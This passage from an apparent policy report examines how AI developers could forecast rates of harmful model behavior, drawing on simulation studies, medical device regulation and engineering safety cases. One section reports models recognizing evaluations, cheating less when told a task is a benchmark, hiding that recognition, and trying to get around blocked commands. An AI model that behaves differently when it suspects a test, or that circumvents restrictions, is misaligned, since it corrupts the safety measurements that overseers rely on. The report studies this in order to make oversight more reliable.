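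The first forecasts beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) and rates estimated from the older test in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13). Neither result is strong evidence that the simulation was better. The revised forecasts did better, particularly against the older test, which they beat in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes that had favored the simulation. Correcting them reduced the count against the older test to 6 of 9 (p = 0.047), and the team says this result should no longer count as confirming its registered hypothesis.

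We know this because the team registered its forecasts publicly and published every version. A law that required only a forecast and a later accuracy report would let a developer improve its forecasts after release and present them as the originals. Requiring the developer to deposit the original forecasts with a regulator or a public registry would prevent that.

### Where the errors came from

To find out why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again, this time using people's real conversations with GPT-5.4. Any large difference between this simulation and the measured rates must come from the simulation itself, since the model and the users are the same. They then compared this simulation with the first one to measure the effect of using older conversations.

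Most of the large errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced ChatGPT's operating conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from what customers use, and says it has since fixed this. If the fix works, forecasts for later chat models should have far fewer extreme errors.

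The same comparison would help a regulator judge a missed forecast fairly. If a forecast failed because users changed what they asked for, the developer could show that the simulation was accurate on the new conversations, which a developer with a careless simulation could not do.

Rates also varied over the life of a single model, and for the typical category they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Changes that OpenAI makes to its models' instructions after release may explain some of this, as may changes in what people ask. Williams and colleagues conclude that using only the most recent conversations might give better forecasts. Because rates vary, even an accurate forecast gives customers an average over some period, and the developer should state which period.

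### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, can distort any rate a developer measures before release. Suppose a model takes 10 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks but none when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half of the developer's test cases, the developer will measure a rate of 5 per 100,000. If it suspects one in 99% of them, the measured rate will be 0.1. Running more test cases would reduce the random error in that figure but would not correct the bias.

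Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as real use or tests. It classed 98.9% to 100% of records from each group of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

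A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In 26.8% of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that it was being evaluated. It did so in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Simulated chats therefore avoided most of the signs of evaluation awareness that traditional tests produce.

The latest models recognize tests more often. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples at its maximum reasoning setting. Apollo told OpenAI that the low rates of misbehavior it had seen, including the 17 false labels in 10,000 runs, were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given the evaluation awareness and the short testing period. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's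 Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Awareness of being tested seems to make Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, look safer than it is in at least one setting. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice found that adding one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark reduced the model's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had little effect on the model's predecessor, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. This was a small test that took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

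OpenAI's own agents, by contrast, behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six showed this gap, so a rate based on the tests would have been too high. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. True and false descriptions of the purpose moved its performance in opposite directions. A model might, for example, mistake a blocked command for a test of its persistence and try to get around it.

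To correct for evaluation awareness, developers would therefore have to measure its effect for each model and kind of behavior instead of adding a standard margin to every test result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for not measuring this effect. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but according to cheema it gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior had changed.

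Discarding cases in which a model mentions a test is not enough either, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Developers should also be wary of excusing harmful actions because the model believed that nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had attempted an attack on real people during a test. In replications, it often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They recommend that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

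### Simulating agents

Replaying a chat is easy because the new model only has to write a reply. An agent also runs commands, and the results depend on files and services that may have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the deletions that the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier commands and results, and read-only access to network services. They then used another model to tell simulated records from real ones. This judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

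GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in these simulations and in real work. This suggests that the simulations were realistic, but the comparison doesn't test a forecast, because the model was the same in both. Williams and colleagues also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not compare that forecast with measured rates.

OpenAI used this method for the Astra coding figures, where the simulation was somewhat less convincing. When a model had to pick the real record from a pair of one original and one simulated record, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about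 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. Stated awareness is therefore less likely to explain Astra's better result, though Astra may have recognized some tests without mentioning it.

OpenAI presents the Astra simulation as a way to compare two models. The system card's change log, which runs to September 29, 2026, lists no comparison of the simulated rates with those in real coding work after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still includes deployment simulation among the company's methods. But the published evidence that its forecasts are accurate comes from consumer chat, and many deployers would most want forecasts for agents that can delete a database.

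### Checks by outsiders

Outside auditors usually can't see a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to OpenAI's models. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

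Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Auditors usually can't see a model's chain of thought. For the dishonesty categories, hiding it from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

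A companion study of five OpenAI models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found larger errors, with 95% of the WildChat estimates within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents than for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

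An auditor with WildChat could therefore catch a large misstatement about ordinary chat. If a developer forecasts 1 harmful reply per 100,000, a finding of 50 per 100,000 would need explaining, while a finding of 4 would be compatible with the forecast. Public data could also expose a new kind of failure, since GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat and in real use.

The same conversations can be used to compare developers that would never share their private records. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that uses invented scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. A second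 judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI.

More accurate checks would require access to the developer's own data and methods. Two organizations began trying out such access at OpenAI in November 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's alignment evaluations capture behaviors such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by a six-person team that has the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Auditors with this kind of access could rerun a developer's simulation and check that the developer hadn't left out inconvenient conversations.

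### Rare failures and new uses

A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The hypothetical rate of 10 deletions per 100,000 coding tasks is 20 times higher than that, so simulation could measure it if the developer had enough records of agents doing similar work. For rarer harms, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling dangerous conversations and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

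The search for new kinds of misbehavior has a similar limit. The team reviewed about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misalignment. If the review reliably catches anything that appears at least 10 times, this rules out new kinds that occur more often than about 3 in 100,000. There is little evidence that the review is that reliable. The team knew of only one new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, calculator hacking. An automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1, but calculator hacking was relatively common, so this doesn't show that such a search would catch rarer kinds.

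Past conversations are least informative when a new model can do something that earlier ones couldn't. If a developer adds a tool for making payments, no earlier user will have asked the model to pay a bill, so the simulated rate of unauthorized payments will be zero. Users also give better models longer and riskier work. Even without a new feature, a news event or the start of a school year can change what people ask.

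Williams and colleagues treat their forecasts as conditional on the conversations they sampled. A developer could state that condition and use a small trial release to estimate rates for new features separately. A company launching its first model has no past conversations of its own, so it would have to start with public data or a trial, and its first forecasts should have much wider ranges than OpenAI's.

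## How medicine states rates of harm before sale

For decades, makers of drugs and medical devices have tested new products on a limited number of patients, counted the complications and published the rates when the products went on sale. Replacement heart valves are the closest precedent for a forecast of harmful actions, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares their complication rates with numbers fixed in advance.

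### Heart valves

Before a heart valve trial begins, the maker has to define the complications it will count. These include clots on the valve, *thromboembolism* (a clot that travels and blocks a blood vessel, often causing a stroke), serious bleeding, leaks around the edge of the valve, and *endocarditis* (an infection of the valve or the heart's lining). The maker also specifies which patients can enroll and how long doctors will follow them. When a patient has a medical problem during the trial, an independent committee decides whether it meets one of the definitions and whether the valve caused it.

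The unit is the patient-year, which can be one patient followed for a year or two patients followed for six months each. The operation itself causes many complications in the first 30 days, so the maker reports those separately as a simple percentage. For later complications, the formula is:

rate per 100 patient-years = 100 × late events ÷ late patient-years

The current international standard is ISO 5840-2:2021, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Cardiovascular Implants — Cardiac Valve Prostheses* (2022) reproduces. For a new valve of an established design, it recommends comparing each late rate with an *objective performance criterion*, the average rate for existing valves. These averages come from about 247,000 patient-years of data in makers' applications and published studies. The new valve's observed rate should be less than twice the criterion. For each position in the heart where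 surgeons will use the valve, the trial needs at least 150 patients and 400 patient-years, or 800 patient-years if the valve is for one position only. ISO's *Cardiovascular implants — Cardiac valve prostheses* (2025) amended the standard in March 2025, and a British catalog entry, BSI's *Cardiovascular implants. Cardiac valve prostheses* (2021), lists it as current but under review.

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) for Medtronic's Avalus aortic valve shows how the comparison works. Surgeons at 36 sites implanted the valve in 864 patients, and doctors followed them for 834 late patient-years. The FDA used limits from the 2009 edition of the standard. The last column gives the stricter limits from the 2015 edition, as listed in *Safety, Effectiveness, and Hemodynamic Performance of the Bovine Pericardium Organic Valvular Bioprosthesis* (Rösler, Lucchese and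 colleagues, 2023). All rates and limits are per 100 patient-years.

| Complication | Late events | Avalus rate | Limit the FDA used | 2015 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thromboembolism | 14 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Clot on the valve | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Major bleeding | 21 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Major leak around the valve | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Endocarditis | 11 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Endocarditis is common enough for a trial of this size to be informative. An average valve would have had about 10 cases, and a valve at the limit about 20. The Avalus had 11. A trial with 800 patient-years has roughly an 80% chance of showing that an average valve's rate is below the limit.

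Clots on the valve are much rarer. A valve at the limit would have had only about three during the trial, and the Avalus had none. The FDA's summary gives the 95% upper bound as 0.00%, which would mean that clots were impossible. By the rule of three, the bound is about 0.36 per 100 patient-years, just under the limit of 0.4. Showing that a valve meets the lower 2015 limit would take about 3,750 patient-years without a clot. In the Brazilian study by Rösler and colleagues, a single clot among the aortic patients put the rate at nearly three times that limit. According to the 2021 standard, 800 patient-years gives adequate statistical power for only a couple of the complications it lists.

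The FDA approved the Avalus valve even though its bleeding rate exceeded the limit. All the bleeding was related to drugs that prevent clots, and the FDA found no sign that the valve was directly responsible. That may be right, but many patients with earlier valves presumably took such drugs too, so the drugs alone don't explain why the rate was above the limit. In practice, the maker had to explain why it exceeded the limit, but the sale wasn't automatically blocked. A regulator could treat AI developers the same way, which would be stricter than only requiring them to forecast but more flexible than the hard limit that Levy and Perl propose.

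Some of the standard's rules for doubtful cases would apply directly to AI. If doctors can't determine why a patient's heart failed, the standard counts the death as valve-related, as it does any sudden, unexplained death. A law could count a deletion by an agent as unauthorized unless the record shows that someone permitted it. This would remove a developer's incentive to keep poor records, but it would also overstate the rate.

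### Drug labels

US drug labels usually list side effect rates from clinical trials in a table, with the drug next to a placebo. If 12% of patients on the drug felt sick and 7% on the placebo did, the drug probably accounts for about five of the 12 percentage points. A forecast for a coding agent could similarly compare it with human programmers, who also delete things by mistake.

Labels must also carry a warning that trial rates for different drugs aren't directly comparable and "may not reflect the rates observed in practice". Side effects that doctors and patients report after a drug goes on sale appear in a separate list, generally without rates, because nobody knows how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported.

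European drug information sorts side effects into frequency bands:

| Band | Patients affected | Equivalent per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 | 10,000 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
| Very rare | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 10 |

A further category, "not known", is for side effects whose frequency the maker can't estimate from the available data. EU guidance also covers side effects that are reported after sale but never appeared in the trials. If none of 3,600 trial patients had the side effect, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,200 on its frequency, so the maker should list it as rare rather than very rare.

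Bands suit forecasts that are usually right to within a factor of two or three. For seven of the nine behaviors in the table of GPT-5.4 forecasts above, OpenAI's forecast and the measured rate fall in the same band. One miss was trivial, because the forecast for sexual content (92 per 100,000 replies) and the measured rate (110) fall on either side of a boundary. The other was calculator hacking, the worst of the forecasts. But the bands also hide a real error, because the forecast for invented facts was much too low and still fell in the right band.

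Medicine's frequency terms, such as "rare" and "common", would be misleading if AI developers used them unchanged. For drugs, they describe the share of patients affected during treatment, whereas AI rates are usually per reply or per task. Someone who receives 5,000 replies a year from a chatbot with a harm rate of 10 per 100,000 has about a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, so a harm that is "rare" per reply would be "very common" among such users. Even with drugs, British psychologists have found that people who see only the word "common" guess a frequency far above 10%, so a label should always include the numbers.

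### The Björk–Shiley valve

In 1979, the FDA approved the Björk–Shiley convexo-concave heart valve, in which a disc tilts open and shut between two metal struts. Its maker, Shiley, had reshaped an earlier valve to improve blood flow and reduce clotting. Surgeons worldwide implanted about 86,000 before Shiley stopped selling the valve in 1986.

Mechanical valves are meant to last the rest of the patient's life, so the expected rate of breakage was close to zero. But in some of these valves a strut broke and the disc escaped. About two-thirds of the patients with known fractures died. By the end of 2003, doctors had reported 633 fractures, or about 0.7% of the valves.

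Dutch researchers made a better estimate by tracing everyone in the Netherlands who had received the valve. They found 42 fractures among 2,303 patients with 2,588 valves over an average of 6.6 years. That is about 0.25% per valve each year, or roughly 2.5% over ten years. This is more than three times the share reported worldwide. Dutch surgeons may have used more of the riskier models. Doctors can also miss a fracture when a patient dies suddenly and nobody performs an autopsy.

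Even a trial that met today's standard might not have revealed the problem. At the Dutch rate, a trial with 800 patient-years would have two fractures on average and about a 14% chance of none. If the worldwide figure is right and patients lived with the valve for ten years on average, the expected number would be 0.6, and the chance of none would be more than half. Failures that depend on wear are even harder to detect because they can take years to appear. *Long-term evaluation of TTK Chitra™ heart valve prosthesis* reports that a different mechanical valve failed nine years and five months after surgery. When the FDA reviewed the Avalus trial, only 100 of its patients had reached their two-year checkup.

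Fractures were also much more common than average in large valves, in younger patients and in valves from certain production periods. Once researchers had separate rates for these groups, doctors could compare a patient's risk of fracture with the risk of dying in an operation to replace the valve, which they could not have done with only a count of fractures. For many patients the operation was more dangerous, so leaving the valve in place was the better choice.

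### The ASR hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling its metal-on-metal ASR hip implants outside the US in 2003. In 2005 the FDA cleared one version, a total hip replacement, without requiring a clinical trial, because DePuy argued that it was substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. About 93,000 patients worldwide received an ASR implant.

Surgeons measure the failure of a hip implant by its *revision rate*, the share of patients who need another operation to replace it. Britain's guideline body, NICE, expected good implants to have a rate of at most 10% after ten years. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, recalled its ASR hip implant in August 2010, after the joint registry for England and Wales found revision rates of about 12% and 13% for the implant's two versions after five years. In an internal analysis from 2011, which became public through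 a lawsuit, Johnson & Johnson estimated that 37% of the ASR total hip replacements would fail in less than five years.

Unlike the broken struts, these failures were common enough for a modest trial to detect. If revisions happen at a steady pace, an implant that just meets the NICE benchmark will have about 10 revisions among 200 patients in five years. At the rate the registry recorded, the ASR total hip replacement would have had 26. The obstacle was that the trial would have taken five years, and patients would have had to wait that long for the implant even if it had turned out to be good.

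Registries helped end the harm sooner because they record every operation, including those that go well. In 2007, Australia's registry found that the ASR had a higher revision rate than expected. DePuy withdrew it there in 2009 but did not recall it worldwide until 2010, three years after the finding. Requiring a maker to measure a rate achieves little if nobody has to act when the rate is high.

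The two cases support different requirements for AI. Developers should measure common failures before release, which DePuy did not do, and a law could reasonably require this. For failures as rare as a broken strut, developers can honestly give only an upper bound, and customers have to depend on monitoring after release.

### Reports after sale

The FDA collects reports of harm from drugs and devices in public databases and warns users not to calculate rates from them. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

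reports = true rate × number of patients × share of cases reported

Suppose a device has 200,000 users and 100 reports of an injury. If doctors report half of all cases, there were 200 injuries and the rate is 0.1%. If they report 5%, there were 2,000 and the rate is 1%. A review of 37 studies found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects from drugs went unreported. The share reported also changes over time, since a news story or lawsuit can prompt many reports of old injuries. For many products, the FDA doesn't know the number of users either. Some reports are duplicates, and others describe injuries that the product didn't cause.

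A public database of AI incidents would have the same defects. The Replit deletion became well known because the victim publicized it, and nobody outside the companies involved knows how many similar deletions went unmentioned or how many tasks went well. Developers and deployers can often estimate rates better, because their logs also record uneventful tasks. A law that requires incident reports should therefore also require the number of tasks over which the incidents occurred and an estimate of how many incidents the monitoring misses.

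European law requires medical device makers to compare incidents after sale with the rate they expected. Under Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), they must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of expected side effects, and of incidents not serious enough to need individual reports, where these could change the balance of benefit and risk. Makers measure the increase against the frequency foreseen in their own technical documents and product information, using a statistical method and observation period set in advance in their plan for monitoring the device. Regulators can make their own assessment and order the maker to act.

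A similar rule for diagnostic tests is even closer to AI. Their makers must report significant increases in "expected erroneous results", according to the European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*. The maker of a blood test can accept that some results will be wrong, state how many it expects, and notify the regulator if there are significantly more. An AI developer could do the same with unauthorized deletions.

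However, the statistical threshold would need to change. A device maker that expects five incidents in a year would need to see about 10 before the increase was significant at the usual 5% level, so a real doubling could easily go unreported. An AI service with a million tasks a day and a forecast of 10 deletions per 100,000 tasks would expect 700 deletions a week. About 745 would be a significant increase, though only 6% above the forecast. Williams and colleagues found that AI rates vary from week to week, so the developer would be filing reports constantly. A sensible AI rule would require a report only when the increase was both statistically significant and above some minimum size, perhaps 50%.

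Makers also set their own baseline under Article 88. A maker that forecasts 50 incidents and has 30 has nothing to report, even if a careful maker would have forecast 10. For AI, publishing the forecasts would partly counteract this problem, because a developer that inflated its expected rate to avoid later reports would look worse to customers than its competitors. A regulator could also score the forecasts so that developers gain nothing by overstating.

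### Differences between medicine and AI

Medical trials enroll a narrow group of patients. The Avalus valve trial excluded people with active infections, a history of drug or alcohol abuse or a life expectancy under two years, along with anyone who needed emergency surgery. About 1.3% of its patients had endocarditis within a year. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for a tricuspid valve from Edwards Lifesciences describes patients of whom nearly half had an active infection when they received the valve and about a third used intravenous drugs. Records showed endocarditis in 37.8% of them within a year. The comparison shows how far a rate can shift with the people using the product. It reveals little about which valve is better, because some of those records probably referred to the original infection and the two valves are in different parts of the heart.

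Developers of general-purpose models can't restrict use so tightly, but they could state separate rates for major uses, such as coding and customer service, and say which uses the forecast leaves out. The Edwards approval is also encouraging because the FDA accepted well-documented past use in place of a new clinical trial. Edwards used health records from 204 patients whose surgeons had already implanted similar mitral valves in the tricuspid position without specific approval for that use. OpenAI's simulations rely on roughly the same kind of evidence, although Edwards had outcomes from actual patients.

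A valve also stays the same after approval. The FDA approved the Avalus valve in July 2017, more than three years after the first operation in May 2014, and the trial results still applied to the valve that went on sale. An AI model would be obsolete after a trial that long, and its developer may change its instructions or safeguards at any time. When valve makers modify a design, the standard recommends new clinical studies if the change may affect safety. For AI-enabled devices, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes, so that the maker doesn't need a new review for each one. AI developers could likewise specify which changes would require a new forecast. They would also have to rerun their tests after smaller changes, since even a new instruction might alter how often the model deletes files.

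The medical precedent supports forecasts of spontaneous harm much more than forecasts of misuse. Attackers study a model's test results and look for ways around its defenses. Illnesses don't adapt in this way, although bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug.

AI developers have a large advantage over makers of medical devices because they can test software quickly. A patient-year is one patient followed for one year, and the Avalus trial needed 864 open-heart operations to produce 834 patient-years. OpenAI's simulated coding tasks put no customer at risk, and two models could do exactly the same tasks, whereas a surgeon can't implant two valves in the same patient to see which one causes a stroke. By medicine's standards, a developer with millions of records would find it hard to argue that measuring common harms is too expensive.

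A valve trial counts the harms the law is meant to prevent, such as strokes and deaths, while a simulation counts outputs that a grader judges harmful. Unlike AI models, which might act differently when tested, valves behave the same in a trial as outside it. Surgeons and patients sometimes don't, but a committee independent of the maker reviews complications, and FDA staff examine the results. AI developers usually choose the test cases and run the grader themselves. They could give an outside committee a random sample of the graded outputs, including ones the grader passed, which would copy one of the best features of medical trials at modest cost.

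### AI in medical devices

The FDA already faces many of these differences because it regulates medical devices that use AI. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that makers test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Performance can drift as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. The FDA asked hospitals, companies and others how they measure performance in real use, what triggers a closer investigation and how they balance human review against automated monitoring. It stressed that the request did not propose new policy.

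In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to a summary by the law firm Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI Enabled* (2026), the paper proposes a framework in which the evidence expected of a device depends on how independently it acts and how much its output matters to the patient's care. Before sale, the maker would put the device through a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. After sale, the maker might have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as its own product.

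That last point matters because the device maker often deploys somebody else's model. The FDA paper discusses letting the model's developer submit a confidential file on the model directly to the agency. However, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety independently. A published forecast from the developer could give the device maker a starting point, but the maker would need its own rate for its patients, because a chatbot that rarely invents facts in ordinary conversation may do so more often when a nurse asks about drug doses.

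The FDA has not settled on any of this. Its paper is not even draft guidance (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026), and it contains 26 questions, some about agents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part risk assessment but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful products (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

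Monitoring after sale is also unfinished. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has authorized over 1,600 AI-enabled devices but has no central way to track how they perform in use, and has now commissioned a monitoring system. Until that system works, regulators will have no routine way to compare the performance makers measured before sale with the devices' performance in hospitals.

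## Failure-rate claims in engineering and AI safety cases

A heart valve trial can measure the rate of strokes because strokes are common enough to count. But engineers who design aircraft and nuclear reactors have to make claims about accident rates far too low to establish by testing alone. They support these claims with safety cases, which combine test results with reasoning about how the system works.

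### How a safety case reaches a number

A safety case begins with a claim, such as that a coding agent will permanently destroy customer data in fewer than one task in a million. To show this by testing alone, the deployer would have to run about 3 million tasks without a loss.

A permanent loss requires the agent to delete data without permission and the backup to fail. A run of 30,000 tasks without an unauthorized deletion gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of such deletions, and 300 successful practice restorations give an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the backup's failure rate. The deployer can multiply these bounds to argue that the rate of permanent loss is at most one in a million, with about a hundredth of the testing needed to show this directly.

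The deployer should also state its confidence in the claim. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. But that accounts only for chance in the tests. The argument itself may be wrong, for instance because backups fail more often after a real deletion than in a drill. A simple formula includes this doubt:

overall probability = c × p + (1 − c) × q

Here c is the confidence that the argument is sound, p is the probability of a loss if it is, and q is the probability of a loss if it isn't. Suppose the deployer is 90% sure of its argument, and the backups would be useless if the argument were wrong. Then p is one in a million, q is 1 in 10,000, and the overall probability is about 11 in a million. Doubt about the argument contributes ten times as much as the calculated rate. Even at 99% confidence, that doubt would contribute as much as the calculated rate.

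*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) is a study group's report for a British committee on nuclear safety. The group found that people usually have less confidence in assessments of software than in assessments of conventional engineering. It recommended that regulators define how much confidence an adequate safety case needs.

### When failures share a cause

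Engineers often present such arguments as a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backward from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of events that must all occur to cause the accident, if those events are independent. They add the probabilities when any one of several routes is enough to cause it, which is accurate when the probabilities are small.

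The deployer's argument covers only one route to a permanent loss. Suppose an engineer notices another. In one deletion out of 20, the agent is using an administrator's credential that also gives it access to the backups, and it erases those too.

| Route to a permanent loss | Calculation | Losses per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the data, and the backup fails for an unrelated reason | 1/10,000 × 1/100 | 1 |
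| Agent deletes the data and the backup with the same credential | 1/10,000 × 1/20 | 5 |
| Either | | 6 |

The credential is a *common cause*, a single fault that defeats two protections. It makes the true rate six times the claimed limit, although both of the original tests were accurate. It also means that removing the agent's access to the backups would reduce the total rate from 6 to 1 per million, while making the backup system ten times as reliable would reduce it only to 5.1.

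Copies of the same program are an extreme case. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, explains that duplicate hardware helps because parts mostly break at random, but duplicate software does not improve reliability because every copy receives the same inputs and has the same faults. AI developers who use one model to monitor another should worry about a milder version of this problem, since a hidden instruction that misleads the agent may also mislead a monitor with similar training.

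*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests representing such links with *copulas*, formulas that describe how strongly different variables move together. It gives correlated failures across several AI agents as an example. But a copula's accuracy depends on evidence about how often the failures coincide, and for rare failures there may be almost no such evidence.

### One catastrophe per billion flight hours

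The best-known failure rate in engineering is aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and colleagues explain how regulators arrived at it. Commercial aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and regulators decided that system failures should cause no more than a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. An aircraft has roughly a hundred critical systems, so each was allowed a hundredth of that rate.

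The figure is therefore a target that regulators worked out from how safe flying already was. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, places it on a scale that matches words to numbers.

| Term | Probability per flight hour | Worst effect allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort |
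| Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Physical distress, possibly with injuries |
| Extremely remote | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people |
| Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft |

Manufacturers can often use component failure rates and a fault tree to calculate whether hardware meets the target, but the FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable. It also expects manufacturers to look for common causes that could make several components fail together, and it prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is.

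Regulators don't ask for a failure rate for software. The FAA instead accepts *development assurance*, a set of checks on how the manufacturer specifies, writes and tests the program, with stricter checks where a failure would do more harm. The main software standard had over 60 objectives when Littlewood and colleagues examined it, and engineers had to trace every part of the code back to a requirement. If the FAA found a fault, it expected the company to correct both the fault and the weakness in its process that had let it through. But the study group found no independent evidence that meeting the objectives was necessary or sufficient for safe software, and the case for them rested on practitioners' experience.

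Opponents of a duty to forecast could point out that aviation has an excellent safety record without requiring failure rates for software. The FAA also doesn't expect manufacturers to quantify the chance of crew errors, because it considers this infeasible at present. An AI agent resembles both the software and the crew, since it is complex software that makes judgments a person might otherwise make.

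However, aviation's substitute for a software failure rate would be hard to apply to AI. An engineer can trace a line of flight-control code to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do this for the billions of learned numbers in an AI model. AI developers can also measure common failures by simulating large numbers of tasks. The aviation precedent is a stronger objection to the limit that Levy and Perl propose than to a requirement to state estimates, because the limit would require statistical proof that aircraft manufacturers don't have to provide for software.

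Aviation's way of checking the process may be easier to copy. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to inspect everything, so it appoints engineers who work for the manufacturer but report directly to the FAA. Four of them oversaw the roughly 250,000 lines of code in the Boeing 777's main flight control system. Littlewood and colleagues worried that engineers so close to a project might lack an outsider's perspective, but thought their greater knowledge outweighed this risk. Outside assessors working within an AI company would have a similar advantage.

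### The software at Sizewell B

Britain's nuclear regulator uses estimated failure rates for software, but it limits how low those estimates can be. The test case was Sizewell B, a nuclear power station whose main system for shutting down the reactor in an emergency relied on computers.

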